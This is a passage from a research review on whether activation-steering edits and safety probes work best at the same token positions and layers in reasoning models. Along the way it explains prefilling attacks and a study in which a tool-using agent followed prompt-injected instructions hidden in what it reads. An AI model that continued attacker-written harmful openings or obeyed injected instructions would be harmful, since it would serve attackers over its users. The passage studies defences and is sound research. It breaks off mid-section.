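Even for harmful text, readability rises only up to a point and then falls. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran stored texts from other datasets through the 8B model and trained probes to tell the safe ones from the unsafe ones. On a source held out of training, the AUROC averaged over layers was 0.801 at the last prompt token, 0.886 at t₂, 0.912 at both t₃ and t₄, and 0.862 at t₇. In the 1.5B model, it peaked at t₄ (0.891) and fell to 0.826 at t₇. These peaks still come later than the peak in leverage, but t₇ is a poor position for both detecting the risk and changing it.

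The stored texts may have made the task too easy. When the researchers held out each group of sources in turn, probes separated the safe and unsafe texts in two of the six groups almost perfectly by the second token, probably because of differences in format. The experiment on the model's own outputs is therefore better evidence, although it covers fewer positions.

### Qwen3-8B

Zhang and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which already responds safely to about 80% of the StrongREJECT requests. They trained a separate vector for each position and used a single seed. Safety rose by 5.9 points at t₀, 4.4 at t₁, 2.2 at t₂ and 2.9 at t₃, but fell by 4.8 at t₄. On the second set, the changes ranged from −0.9 to +2.2 points.

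These differences are too small to locate a peak. The standard error of each StrongREJECT gain is a little over 3 points if the edited and unedited outputs are independent. The safe rate without any edit varied from 76.6% to 81.7% across the five comparisons, nearly as much as the largest gain. A real peak at t₀ would contradict the pattern in the other three models. The vectors could also have failed for the same reason as the one trained at t₃ in the 8B model.

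### Prediction over the whole chain of thought

The nine positions in the sweep cover a tiny part of a chain that can run to thousands of tokens. Other studies have tested predictions much later in the chain, but their results differ on how predictability changes with position.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. A probe on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, whether the final answer would be a refusal. A classifier given only the word itself did little better than guessing. The reason given in *First Token Matters* (2026) is that openers such as "Okay" rise towards the top of the model's predictions in the last layers whether or not the output turns out harmful.

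To follow the signal through the chain, Ri and colleagues measured

J = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / V,

where μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for answers that end in refusal and in compliance, and V is the total variance within the two groups. A larger J means that the groups are easier to separate. In all four models J started high, fell through the middle of the reasoning and rose again at the end.

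This result may not contradict the rise in the 8B model, because the two cover very different numbers of tokens. J was measured at 100 evenly spaced points, which are about five tokens apart in a chain of 500 tokens, so everything from t₁ to t₄ would fall between the first point and the second. A probe could improve over these few tokens and still get worse over the next few hundred. The models also differ, and so do the labels, since an answer can comply with a request without being harmful.

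*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found instead that prediction improved steadily over the course of the reasoning. In two versions of the 7B reasoning model s1, its probes' F1 score for predicting whether the final response would be safe rose from 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. *ForeSight* (2026) trained a classifier on the first generated token and applied it to later ones without retraining. The classifier stayed useful in both models tested, but its performance declined at later tokens in Qwen3-8B. Part of that decline may come from the lack of retraining, since the signal could remain in the activations in a different form.

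*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, a probe's refusal score dropped suddenly over the last few tokens before the answer. Reading the probe shortly before that drop would give a much more reassuring score than reading it at the end.

Probability theory gives a reason to expect predictions to improve with more text. Let Y be 1 if the output is safe and 0 otherwise, and let p be the chance of a safe output given the text so far. Then

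Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term on the right is the part of the outcome that the text has already settled, and the second is the part still open. As the text grows, the settled part never shrinks. Suppose that half of all outputs are safe, so the total is 0.25. If p is 0.4 for half the requests and 0.6 for the other half, only 0.01 is settled. If p later becomes 0.05 for half the requests and 0.95 for the other half, 0.2025 is settled and 0.0475 remains open.

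A perfect predictor would therefore never get worse, but a linear probe that reads a single activation can, because the relevant information may be in the activations of earlier tokens or take a form the probe can't use. This may be why some of the measured curves fall.

Ri and colleagues also estimated how much of the outcome was still undecided. They cut each chain of reasoning short, generated eight final answers from the part they kept, and calculated 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. With the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models. For a single chain, a value of 0.2 means about 95% of the answers agree.

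Sometimes a model's reasoning determines whether it refuses a request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) selected prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on the chain of thought it happened to write. A probe on the prompt alone can't reliably predict the outcome for these prompts.

The figures from Ri and colleagues suggest that later edits have less room to change the outcome, but they don't measure the effect of an edit. An edit can change an outcome that is nearly settled in ordinary text, because it can lead the model to write something it would otherwise almost never write.

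In practice, detectors may need far more than nine tokens. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares an older detector with a new one, both of which monitor an answer as a model writes it. On harmful answers from the model InternLM3-8B, the older detector first raised an alarm a median of 10.8% of the way through, and the new one did so at 17.0%. In a 500-token answer, these points are roughly tokens 54 and 85. The new detector caught more harmful answers (87.0% against 82.4%) but also raised more false alarms (8.1% against 6.7%). Both would usually respond long after the positions where a single edit had the largest effect in the 8B model.

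### Edits at other positions

Zhu and Zhu (2026) provide the closest independent support for early editing in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They started steering at the last token of the prompt and either stopped after one or five tokens or continued throughout. Across four models and five tasks, including safety and politeness, the short edits often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general abilities. A brief edit could affect the format of the final answer even after unedited reasoning.

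This agrees with the strong result at the prompt boundary in the 8B model. But Zhu and Zhu began every edit at the same token, so their results show that a short early edit can be enough but don't show that a late one would do worse. They also chose the edit strength separately for each duration and trained no probes.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the timing of edits meant to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards step-by-step reasoning on school maths problems. It found that changing a single internal feature early could trigger this reasoning. The edit changed the most likely first token from a number to "Let", as in "Let's". Part of the advantage of early edits is trivial, because some unedited answers end after about three tokens and leave nothing for a later edit to change.

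Other studies show why a probe and an edit must use the same site to be comparable. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted a model's final yes-or-no answer from the activation at the last token before the reasoning. On two of their four tasks, the AUROC was above 0.98 in all five models. On logical deduction, where the reasoning usually helped more, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Adding the direction they had used for prediction could also flip answers, and did so more often than adding perpendicular vectors of the same length. However, they added it at every token after the one they had probed, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer, but not how much an edit at the probed token would have done.

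Researchers can also find a position where they can predict the outcome but no edit there that usefully changes it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles by trial and error. Probes for whether the final answer would be correct improved over most of the solution and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 at the end. The researchers then steered at several kinds of token, such as the numbers and operators in a calculation, using vectors from probes, mean differences and direct training. In their comparison of attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that corrected 5 spoiled 3 or 4 others. Steering at more points mostly spoiled more answers. This model therefore has no best point for steering to compare with the best point for prediction.

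Where an edit has the most effect also depends on where the model handles the information the edit is meant to change. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered models towards a different rhyme while they wrote couplets. Editing the last word of the first line worked in every model. Editing the line break just after it, which also comes before the second line, worked only in some models and was somewhat weaker. The paper suggests that later tokens also take information directly from the last word, so an edit at the line break misses part of it.

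An edit well after the opening tokens can be effective when the relevant choice comes late. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) added a direction for confidence at the last token of a sentence in which a model proposes an answer, often well into its reasoning. This changed whether the model accepted the answer or went back to reconsider, and did so more reliably than rewriting the sentence in more confident or more hesitant words. The test looked at the next token and at whether the reasoning ended within 128 tokens, so it covers a much shorter stretch of text than the safety experiments.

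## Why can an early edit redirect the whole answer when a later one does little?

An early edit can change a word that much of the later text depends on. In the 8B model that Zhang and colleagues studied, an edit at the third token of the reasoning usually changes the next word from "I" to "the", and this one word accounts for about 98% of the gain in safety. As the model writes more, the existing text determines more of the outcome, so the outcome is easier to predict and fewer choices remain that could change it.

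### Prediction improves as open choices run out

Let H be 1 if the finished output is harmful and 0 if it is safe. For a given request, let Vₜ be the probability that H = 1 once the model has written t tokens. If the model picks the next token w with probability p(w), then

Vₜ = Σ p(w) Vₜ₊₁(w),

where Vₜ₊₁(w) is the risk after adding w. Any particular token can raise or lower the risk, but the average over all possible next tokens equals the present risk. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

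Because the average change is zero whatever the model has written so far, changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, and their variances add up. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, calls the average squared change at a token its harm information,

Iₜ = E[(Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁)²],

and proves that these terms add up to the variance of the outcome:

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + … = Var(H).

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, which limits the total harm information the tokens can carry. The harm information of the tokens so far adds up to Var(Vₜ), the spread in risk across the texts the model might have written by then. This is the settled part of the outcome described earlier. It never shrinks as the model writes, and any increase reduces the remaining uncertainty, E[Vₜ(1 − Vₜ)], by the same amount. A wider spread makes harmful and safe outputs easier to tell apart, but less remaining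 uncertainty means that fewer of the model's natural continuations would change the outcome.

Suppose a request leads to a harmful output half the time. At one token, the model samples one of two equally likely words, and the risk becomes either 0.1 or 0.9. At the next token, it again samples one of two equally likely words, which moves a risk of 0.9 to either 0.8 or 1, and a risk of 0.1 to either 0 or 0.2.

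| | Before the fork | After the fork | After the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible risks | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1 |
| AUROC of a perfect predictor | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Spread, Var(V) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Remaining uncertainty, E[V(1 − V)] | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The AUROC of 0.90 comes from comparing pairs of harmful and safe outputs. After the fork, 90% of the harmful outputs are on the bad branch and 90% of the safe ones are on the good branch. A random harmful output therefore has a higher risk than a random safe one 81% of the time and the same risk 18% of the time. Counting ties as half gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

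Choosing the better word at the fork would cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.1. One token later, the outcome is much easier to predict, but choosing the better word on the bad branch lowers the risk only from 0.9 to 0.8.

The second gain is small for a general reason. Suppose that the risk is V, and that a word with probability q would lower it by d. To keep the average at V, the other words must lead to an average risk of V + qd/(1 − q). A risk can't exceed 1, so

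d ≤ (1 − q)(1 − V)/q.

When harm is already likely, no likely next word can lower the risk by much. The current risk is an average over the words the model might choose next, so a likely word with a much lower risk would already have brought that average down. For example, if the risk is 0.9, a word with a probability of 0.5 can lower it by at most 0.1.

### What the argument leaves out

The limit on d matters only for common words. With V = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the formula gives 9.9, which is too large to restrict the change in risk. An edit that forces a rare phrase such as "I should stop here" might therefore still take the risk from 0.9 to almost zero. So the argument is a reason to expect later edits to have smaller effects, but not a proof that they will.

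Uncertainty also declines only on average. In a single text it can grow again, for example if a model that seemed about to refuse writes "However" and the risk jumps from 0.1 to 0.5. Some important choices therefore come late in the text.

Real probes may also do worse than the perfect predictor, for example because they read the wrong token. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into partly written answers. Probes on these inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text better as the answer grew longer. The last token of the answer itself gave a much weaker signal, although the preceding text was the same.

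An edit can't undo harm that the model has already written. If the text contains a full set of dangerous instructions, the risk is 1, and it stays at 1 even if an edit makes the model apologize and stop. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, harmful reasoning alone makes an output count as unsafe. But harm already written can't explain why edits lose their effect within the first nine tokens, when the model has written little more than "Okay, so I'm".

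Better prediction doesn't explain much of that early decline either. On StrongREJECT, the gain from the same edit fell from 49 points at t₂ to 27 at t₄, while the probe's AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.750. If the probe scores for safe and unsafe outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the probe accounts for about 12% of the outcome's variance at t₂ and 16% at t₄. The text may have settled the outcome more than the probe detects, but these figures don't suggest that it is nearly decided.

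Another gap is the weak effect of an edit at the first token, where the most uncertainty remains. A likely reason is that the next token is almost fixed. In all 819 unedited runs on StrongREJECT, the second token was a comma. With the text held fixed, a vector of length 1 at the first token changed the next-token predictions by a KL of only 0.000002, compared with 0.093 at the third. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the token after the comma is almost as predictable ("so" in 99.8% of runs), yet an edit at the comma gains 55 points.

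### One changed word

An edit can affect later text through the next token or through the keys and values that the model stores for the edited token. To separate these routes, Zhang and colleagues generated each output in four ways, with the vector at layer 20 and t₂:

1. In the unedited run, the model writes everything as usual.
2. In the full edit, they add the vector once and let the model continue freely.
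3. In the token-only run, they leave the activation alone but make the model continue from the next token that the full edit produced.
4. In the state-only run, they edit the activation but make the model continue from the next token of the unedited run.

With three seeds and both test sets, this came to 8,676 outputs. The table shows the percentage-point gain in safe outputs over the unedited run, first for StrongREJECT and then for the second set.

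| | Original next token | Next token from the full edit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation unedited | 0 / 0 | +49.6 / +26.8 |
| Activation edited | −0.2 / +0.7 | +50.7 / +27.3 |

Replacing the token alone achieves almost the whole gain. Editing the activation achieves nothing if the token stays the same, and adds only 1.1 points on StrongREJECT and 0.5 on the second set if the token has already been replaced. Both increases could easily be due to chance. The 98% figure refers to the average gain, so the two methods may not correct the answers to exactly the same requests.

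In a check of 272 StrongREJECT requests with one seed, the full edit changed the next token in 256, every time from "I" to "the". A plausible but untested reason for the large effect is that "Okay, so the" tends to lead to a description of what the user is asking for, while "Okay, so I'm" leads straight into the task.

The model rarely makes this choice in unedited runs, where it writes "I" at that point about 95% of the time. Even if it wrote "the" in all the other cases, and "the" lowered the risk from 0.71 to 0.21, the harm information of this token would be only about 0.013, or 6% of the outcome's variance. A token can therefore explain little of the variance in unedited runs and still have a large effect when an edit changes it.

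After the edit, the model seems to give safe answers it could already write. Zhang and colleagues took the outputs that changed from unsafe to safe and compared the first 20 words of each with the model's own unedited refusals and with the safe answers in the training pairs. On StrongREJECT, 77% were closer in wording to the model's own refusals, as were 72% on the second set. The average difference in similarity was small (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1), so this is only modest evidence that the edit triggers the model's existing refusal behavior.

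The data used to build the vector are also consistent with the edit changing the wording. In 123 of the 170 training pairs, the safe and unsafe texts begin with the same three tokens. Identical text produces identical activations, so these pairs contribute nothing to the mean difference at t₂. That difference comes entirely from the other 47 pairs, whose openings differ, so it may reflect how safe reasoning tends to begin as much as whether it is safe.

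The four-way test covers one model, one layer and one position. It doesn't show why the edit still gains 45 points at t₃, where the next token is usually "'m", or why it gains so little from t₆ onwards. The vector may mainly promote certain words that make sense as continuations only near the start. Repeating the test at each position would show whether this is right.

### Changing the opening words directly

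If the opening words carry the effect, replacing them should make the model safer without any edit to its activations. The forced phrases did this, raising the safe rate on StrongREJECT from 28% to between 64% and 78%. They also moved the positions where an edit works:

| Forced phrase | Gain at 3rd token after it | 4th token | 5th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First," | +1.8 | +12.2 | +12.0 |
| "Initially," | +3.7 | +14.9 | +11.8 |
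| "First, let me think." | +0.1 | +7.6 | +1.3 |

After the longest phrase, an edit works best at the tenth token of the reasoning but has almost no effect at the ninth. The number of tokens written so far can't explain such a jump. The effect seems to depend on whether the model has reached a point where a different word would lead it to treat the request differently.

With the opening "First,", edits at the fourth and fifth tokens produce nearly equal gains, and the gains vary by several points between seeds. Zhang and colleagues also reused a vector trained on other openings, and one trained on these phrases might work best at a different token. The experiment therefore shows that the best position changes with the wording, but it doesn't establish a rule about the fourth token.

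### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another likely choice leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, they let a model write an answer, go back to each token, substitute the other likely choices, and generate many continuations from each. They then look for sudden changes in the mix of final answers.

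They applied this method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34. After that single token, nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks were at content words, such as the year in a question about the current head of state, but others were at punctuation marks or spaces, which a reader could easily miss.

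Sampling too few continuations can also produce forks that aren't real. *Forking Fast* includes the same 8B DeepSeek model that Zhang and colleagues edited, but answering multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of continuations from each point, most apparent jumps disappeared and a few sharp ones remained. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving the error takes four times as many.

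Measurements can also be too far apart. In another model, Llama 3 8B, measuring every 16 tokens instead of every 4 effectively missed the forks, raising the error near them from 0.067 to 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing edits at positions that far apart could also miss the best one. For the DeepSeek model, the researchers measured only once per sentence, so we can't tell from their data whether the choice between "I" and "the" is a fork in ordinary text.

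The most direct link between forks and steering comes from Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They told Llama 3.2 3B that a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit and asked for the profit or loss at 25.75. The cost price is 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost price correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and ended with a 3% loss. The probability of the right answer fell sharply at the word "loss", token 114.

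Zur and colleagues built a steering vector from the mean difference between answers that ended correctly and answers that didn't. They tried every token position and kept the vector that classified the outcomes best. It came from around token 200, near the end, where the text probably already contained the answer, and it was right about 80% of the time. They then added this vector at every new token, starting from different points in the original answer. This often produced the right answer when they started before token 114, but almost never when they started later. Starting the edit at token 200, where classification was best, would therefore have given them almost no control over the answer.

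Across positions, steering worked better where the model was more likely to reach the target answer without steering (a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales). This is consistent with the martingale argument, but the evidence is limited because the experiments covered four questions, with ten continuations from each point.

Late activations may also be a poor source of steering vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that activations from just before a model produces a behavior made better vectors than activations from afterwards. This isn't a strict rule, because Zur and colleagues took their vector from near the end and it still worked when they added it early.

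Resampling takes a lot of compute, so some methods look for forks using a signal that takes less. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) chooses where to steer by the entropy of the next token, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. But entropy can also be high when the choice is between synonyms that lead to the same outcome, and it can be low where an edit works best. In the 8B model, the two best places to edit are t₁ and t₂. The next token is "so" in 99.8% of runs after t₁ and "I" in 95% after t₂, so entropy must be low on average at both. A rule based on entropy would tend to select t₃, where the next token varies much more but the gain from editing is somewhat smaller.

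Later text can also undo a change. Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a sentence from a chain of thought, the model often brought the same idea back a few sentences later. They call this resilience, and measure it by how many times they must remove the idea before it stays away. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a related effect, in which earlier reasoning constrains a sentence so strongly that resampling it mostly produces something similar. This happened more often with calculations than with plans. The experiments in both papers changed text rather than activations, but a single activation edit in the middle of a long chain could fail for the same reasons.

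### Safety training acts mostly on the first tokens

Training models to refuse harmful requests gives the opening words of an answer extra weight. Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), compared models before and after safety training and found that their predictions differed mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. It helps explain why prefilling attacks work, where an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The edit at t₂ does roughly the reverse, since one new word near the start leads the model to refuse.

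Young derives this pattern from the martingale. Training changes a model's weights according to the gradient of the expected harm. The contribution of token t to that gradient, Gₜ, satisfies

‖Gₜ‖² ≤ Iₜ · F,

where F is an upper limit on how sensitive the model's token probabilities are to its weights. If a token has no harm information, it contributes nothing to training. When the first few words of an answer decide whether it will be harmful, later tokens therefore stay close to what they were before safety training.

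*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a slightly different reason. Even before safety training, a model that has begun a refusal tends to finish it. Safety training therefore changes little about how the model predicts the later tokens, and mostly changes how likely it is to begin refusing.

Young concludes that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment. This result is exact only if the early tokens fully determine the outcome, and it applies to text the model writes by itself. A prefilling attack starts the answer with text the model would rarely write, and the next words could still matter a great deal. Young therefore proposes penalizing the model during training whenever it fails to recover from a harmful opening.

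Other training methods can also strengthen safety behavior later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared its method with standard DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100. Averaged across three models, the score was 3.3 with DPO and 9.0 with the paper's method, which also made the models more resistant to prefilling attacks. Safety behavior is therefore weak late in an answer partly because of how developers train models, and this could change. Late activation edits might work better in a model that has learned to recover, but showing this would take an experiment with edits.

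### When an edit works through stored activations

In some experiments, an edit affects later output even though every word in between stays the same. The clearest examples come from causal tracing, a method for finding where a model retrieves a fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used it on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, among other models. Take the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". The procedure has three runs:

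1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations and the probability of the right answer.
2. They add random noise to the representation of "Lionel Messi", which usually makes the right answer much less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation to its value from the first run.

The measure of success is the share of the lost probability that returns:

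(P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_normal − P_noisy).

Restoring activations at the last token of the name, in the early to middle layers, strongly affected the answer. The words "plays for" come between the name and the answer and are the same in all three runs. The restored activation can therefore affect the answer only when later tokens attend to it. However, the answer follows within a few tokens, so this doesn't show that the effect would last through hundreds of tokens of free text.

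*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar route when a model answers a question and then states how confident it is. Attention carries information about confidence from the answer's tokens to the line break after the answer, where it collects. Steering at the last token of the answer changed the stated confidence, but steering at the first token, or at the colon just before it, did not. The earlier edits probably failed because the model had not yet processed the answer it was going to assess.

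Rewording text doesn't always reproduce the effect of editing an activation. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, making a sentence sound more or less confident had only about as much effect as a weak edit to the activation at its last token, or slightly less. This shows that the activation matters beyond the wording of the sentence before it. But the edit could work by changing the next token, for example to "Wait", so the result isn't clear evidence that stored activations carry a lasting effect.

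The edit at the comma in the 8B model may combine both routes. With the text held fixed, a vector of length 1 at t₁ changed the predictions for the next token by a KL of 0.0135 and for the token after that by 0.0113. At t₂, the effect almost vanished after one token. The second prediction after the comma decides between "I" and "the", so an edit at the comma could change the keys and values stored there, leave the word "so" as it is, and alter the word that follows. The gain in safety might then still come from one changed word, but that word would appear one token later than the one tested in the four-way experiment at t₂. The fixed-text measurement used a different and much shorter vector than the one that gained 55 points, so testing this would mean repeating the four-way experiment at t₁ with the next two tokens held fixed.

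## Do the layers that show a concept most clearly also steer it best?

The layers that show a concept most clearly sometimes steer it best, but not reliably. In three models that handle text, sound and images, Wang and colleagues found that the layer where a probe best recognized an emotion was 7 to 10 layers away from the layer where an edit best produced it. When a model only has to produce one particular word, layers near the output usually steer best, and a simple way of reading those layers predicts which ones will work. The studies disagree partly because they defined success differently.

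### Emotion in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues collected 375 examples of text, speech and images that express anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all of an example's tokens and trained a probe to classify the emotion. To find the best layer for reading, they trained probes on speech or images and tested them on text, so the probes had to rely on something these kinds of input share. In Qwen2.5-Omni, these probes were about 56% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe trained and tested only on text might do best at a different layer.

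They built the edit vector by taking the mean difference in activations between examples of an emotion and neutral examples, then removing the two directions in which activations vary most. They scaled the vector to 12% of the activation's length, to make edits at different layers comparable, and added it at every token while the model wrote up to 80 tokens. An edit counted as successful if a separate classifier rated the text as more likely to express the intended emotion than unedited text.

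| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for the edit | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 27 is the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. The best layers for editing are between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layers for reading range from 29% to 100%.

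The distance between the peaks makes reading and editing look further apart than they are. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe first reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, so a designer who chose the earliest layer to reach that level would also have chosen the best layer for editing. When accuracy is almost the same over many layers, a small error can move the peak a long way.

Wang and colleagues set two tests, and passing either would count as evidence that reading and editing favor different layers. Probe accuracy and steering effect had to peak at least five layers apart, or the correlation between them across layers had to be below 0.30. Qwen2.5-Omni passed only the distance test, so they made distance the main test for the other two models, which also passed only that test. The correlations were positive in all three models, so layers that were better for reading tended to be better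 for editing too. This made probe accuracy a somewhat useful but imperfect guide to the best layer for editing.

### The 26-fold gap

The headline result of the emotion study is that editing in the middle of the model works 26 times as well as editing at the probe's best layer. It comes from a test with 30 prompts in Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Layers edited | Change in the probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
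|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 | −0.10 |
| 18 | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 | +0.02 |

The figure of 26 compares edits at four layers with an edit at one. The extra layers matter a lot, because in a further test, editing two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of editing each alone (8 of 12 pairs for joy). When the comparison uses one layer on each side, the gap is about sevenfold, and the interval for layer 18 just touches zero.

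Even the sevenfold figure is unstable, because it divides by a number close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.10, which is inside its interval, the ratio would be only 1.5. The difference between the two layers, 0.13, is a safer measure. If the two results are independent, its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.32. Because that interval includes zero, this test alone doesn't establish that layer 18 is better than layer 27.

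A sweep over all 28 layers gives better evidence, with 20 prompts and five seeds for each setting. The effect on joy was largest at layer 18 (+0.19) and close to zero in the first six layers and the last three. The largest effects on anger and sadness were only +0.08 and +0.04, and picking the largest of 28 noisy results tends to overstate the effect. In ratings by another language model, GPT-5.5, the four-layer edit raised joy by 0.25 but anger and sadness by only 0.02 each. The evidence for a best editing layer therefore comes mostly from joy.

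The evidence for a gap is also weaker in MiniCPM-o than the table of peaks suggests. Editing four layers at once raised joy by 0.42 in Phi-4-Multimodal but only 0.02 in MiniCPM-o, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12. One of the four layers was layer 18, next to the single-layer peak at layer 19. Since editing all four had no clear effect, that peak may just be the highest point on a nearly flat curve. That leaves good evidence of a gap in two of the three models.

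### Information present, but the word not yet settled

Wang and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that an edit works best where the activation already carries the emotion but the model's next-word prediction is not yet fixed. They used the logit lens to find when the prediction becomes fixed. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, traces this method to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

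The logit lens takes the step that turns the last layer's vector into predictions and applies it to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

logits = W_U · Norm(h).

Norm rescales the activation h, and the output matrix W_U contains one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the rescaled activation by W_U gives every token a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method needs no training because the model already contains W_U.

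In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the intended emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth among all tokens up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. Edits worked best at around layers 19 and 20, just before this jump. On this interpretation, an edit at layer 27 comes too late because the model has already selected its word.

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for the effect of an edit at layer L:

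effect ∝ max(0, a(L) − θ) × max(0, N − L − τ).

Here a(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and N is the number of the last layer. The first factor is zero until the accuracy exceeds θ, and the second shrinks as fewer layers remain. They fitted θ and τ separately for each model. The formula put the best editing layer at 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which matched the measured peak, and at 16 in Phi-4-Multimodal, where the measured peak was 15. In MiniCPM-o it gave layer 10, but the measured peak was 19.

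The two successes are weak support for the formula, because it is easy to match a single peak by adjusting two numbers, θ and τ. The failure in MiniCPM-o is more informative, because no choice of θ and τ could have prevented it. Neither factor in the formula can be larger after the best probe layer than at that layer, so the formula can never place the best editing layer after the best probe layer. In MiniCPM-o, the best editing layer came nine layers after the best probe layer.

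Wang and colleagues suggest that edits also have to fall within a range of layers that differs between models. They have no way to measure this range independently, so for now this idea only describes the exception. The weak steering in MiniCPM-o could also mean that the measured peak is wrong.

### Late edits in an agent

In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, a different research group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar middle range in a safety task. They studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. They computed the mean difference between activations with and without such an instruction, and measured how far apart the two groups were along that direction at each depth.

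They then took cases in which Qwen3-14B had obeyed the attacker, and had it write its next action again with the edit

h → h − α(u·h − m)u.

The vector u is the mean difference scaled to length 1, and m is the average of u·h in clean contexts. With α = 1, the edit moves the activation to the clean average along u. With α = 2, it moves the activation equally far past that average. An edit succeeded if the agent dropped the attacker's action and still worked on the user's task. The first test covered six cases, with these results at α = 2:

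| Depth in the model | Distance between the groups | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
| 35% | 14 | 3 of 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 4 of 6 |
| 65% | 61 | 3 of 6 |
| 80% | 99 | 0 of 6 |
| 90% | 160 | 0 of 6 |

A larger test of 37 cases confirmed the pattern. Edits at 50% depth succeeded in 68% of cases, and edits at the three middle depths succeeded in 43% on average. At 80% and 90% depth, the rates were only 2% and 4%, although the groups were furthest apart there and the edits moved the activations furthest. The researchers' explanation is similar to the one from the emotion study: the model's action is already determined by the late layers, and an edit there only garbles the wording.

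Even in the middle layers, moderate edits (α ≤ 1) succeeded at most 16% of the time, so making an activation look clean along u was rarely enough to change what the agent did.

This is strong evidence that late edits fail in this task, but weaker evidence that they fail where detection is best, because a large distance between groups doesn't guarantee easy detection. Activations often grow longer with depth, which increases both the distance between groups and the spread within each. In an invented example where scores follow bell curves, groups 20 units apart with a standard deviation of 5 give an AUROC of 0.998, while groups 160 units apart with a standard deviation of 80 give only 0.92.

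The same paper provides limited evidence that detection may also peak nearer the middle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for a detector of multi-step attacks mainly by AUROC, which led them to layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B (about 53% depth) and about layer 42 of 64 in Qwen3-32B (about 66%). The comparison is only suggestive because the models are different and the direction was constructed differently.

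### Speaker traits and word errors

The relationship between reading and editing can change between tasks within a single study. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tested three speech recognition models, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, each with 24 layers in the part that processes sound. The probes read a speaker's sex, age group or accent. For recordings from a group whose speech the model often gets wrong, the edit added a vector pointing towards a group with fewer errors. The edit succeeded if the transcript had fewer wrong words.

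They then compared probe accuracy at each layer with the largest reduction in errors from an edit there:

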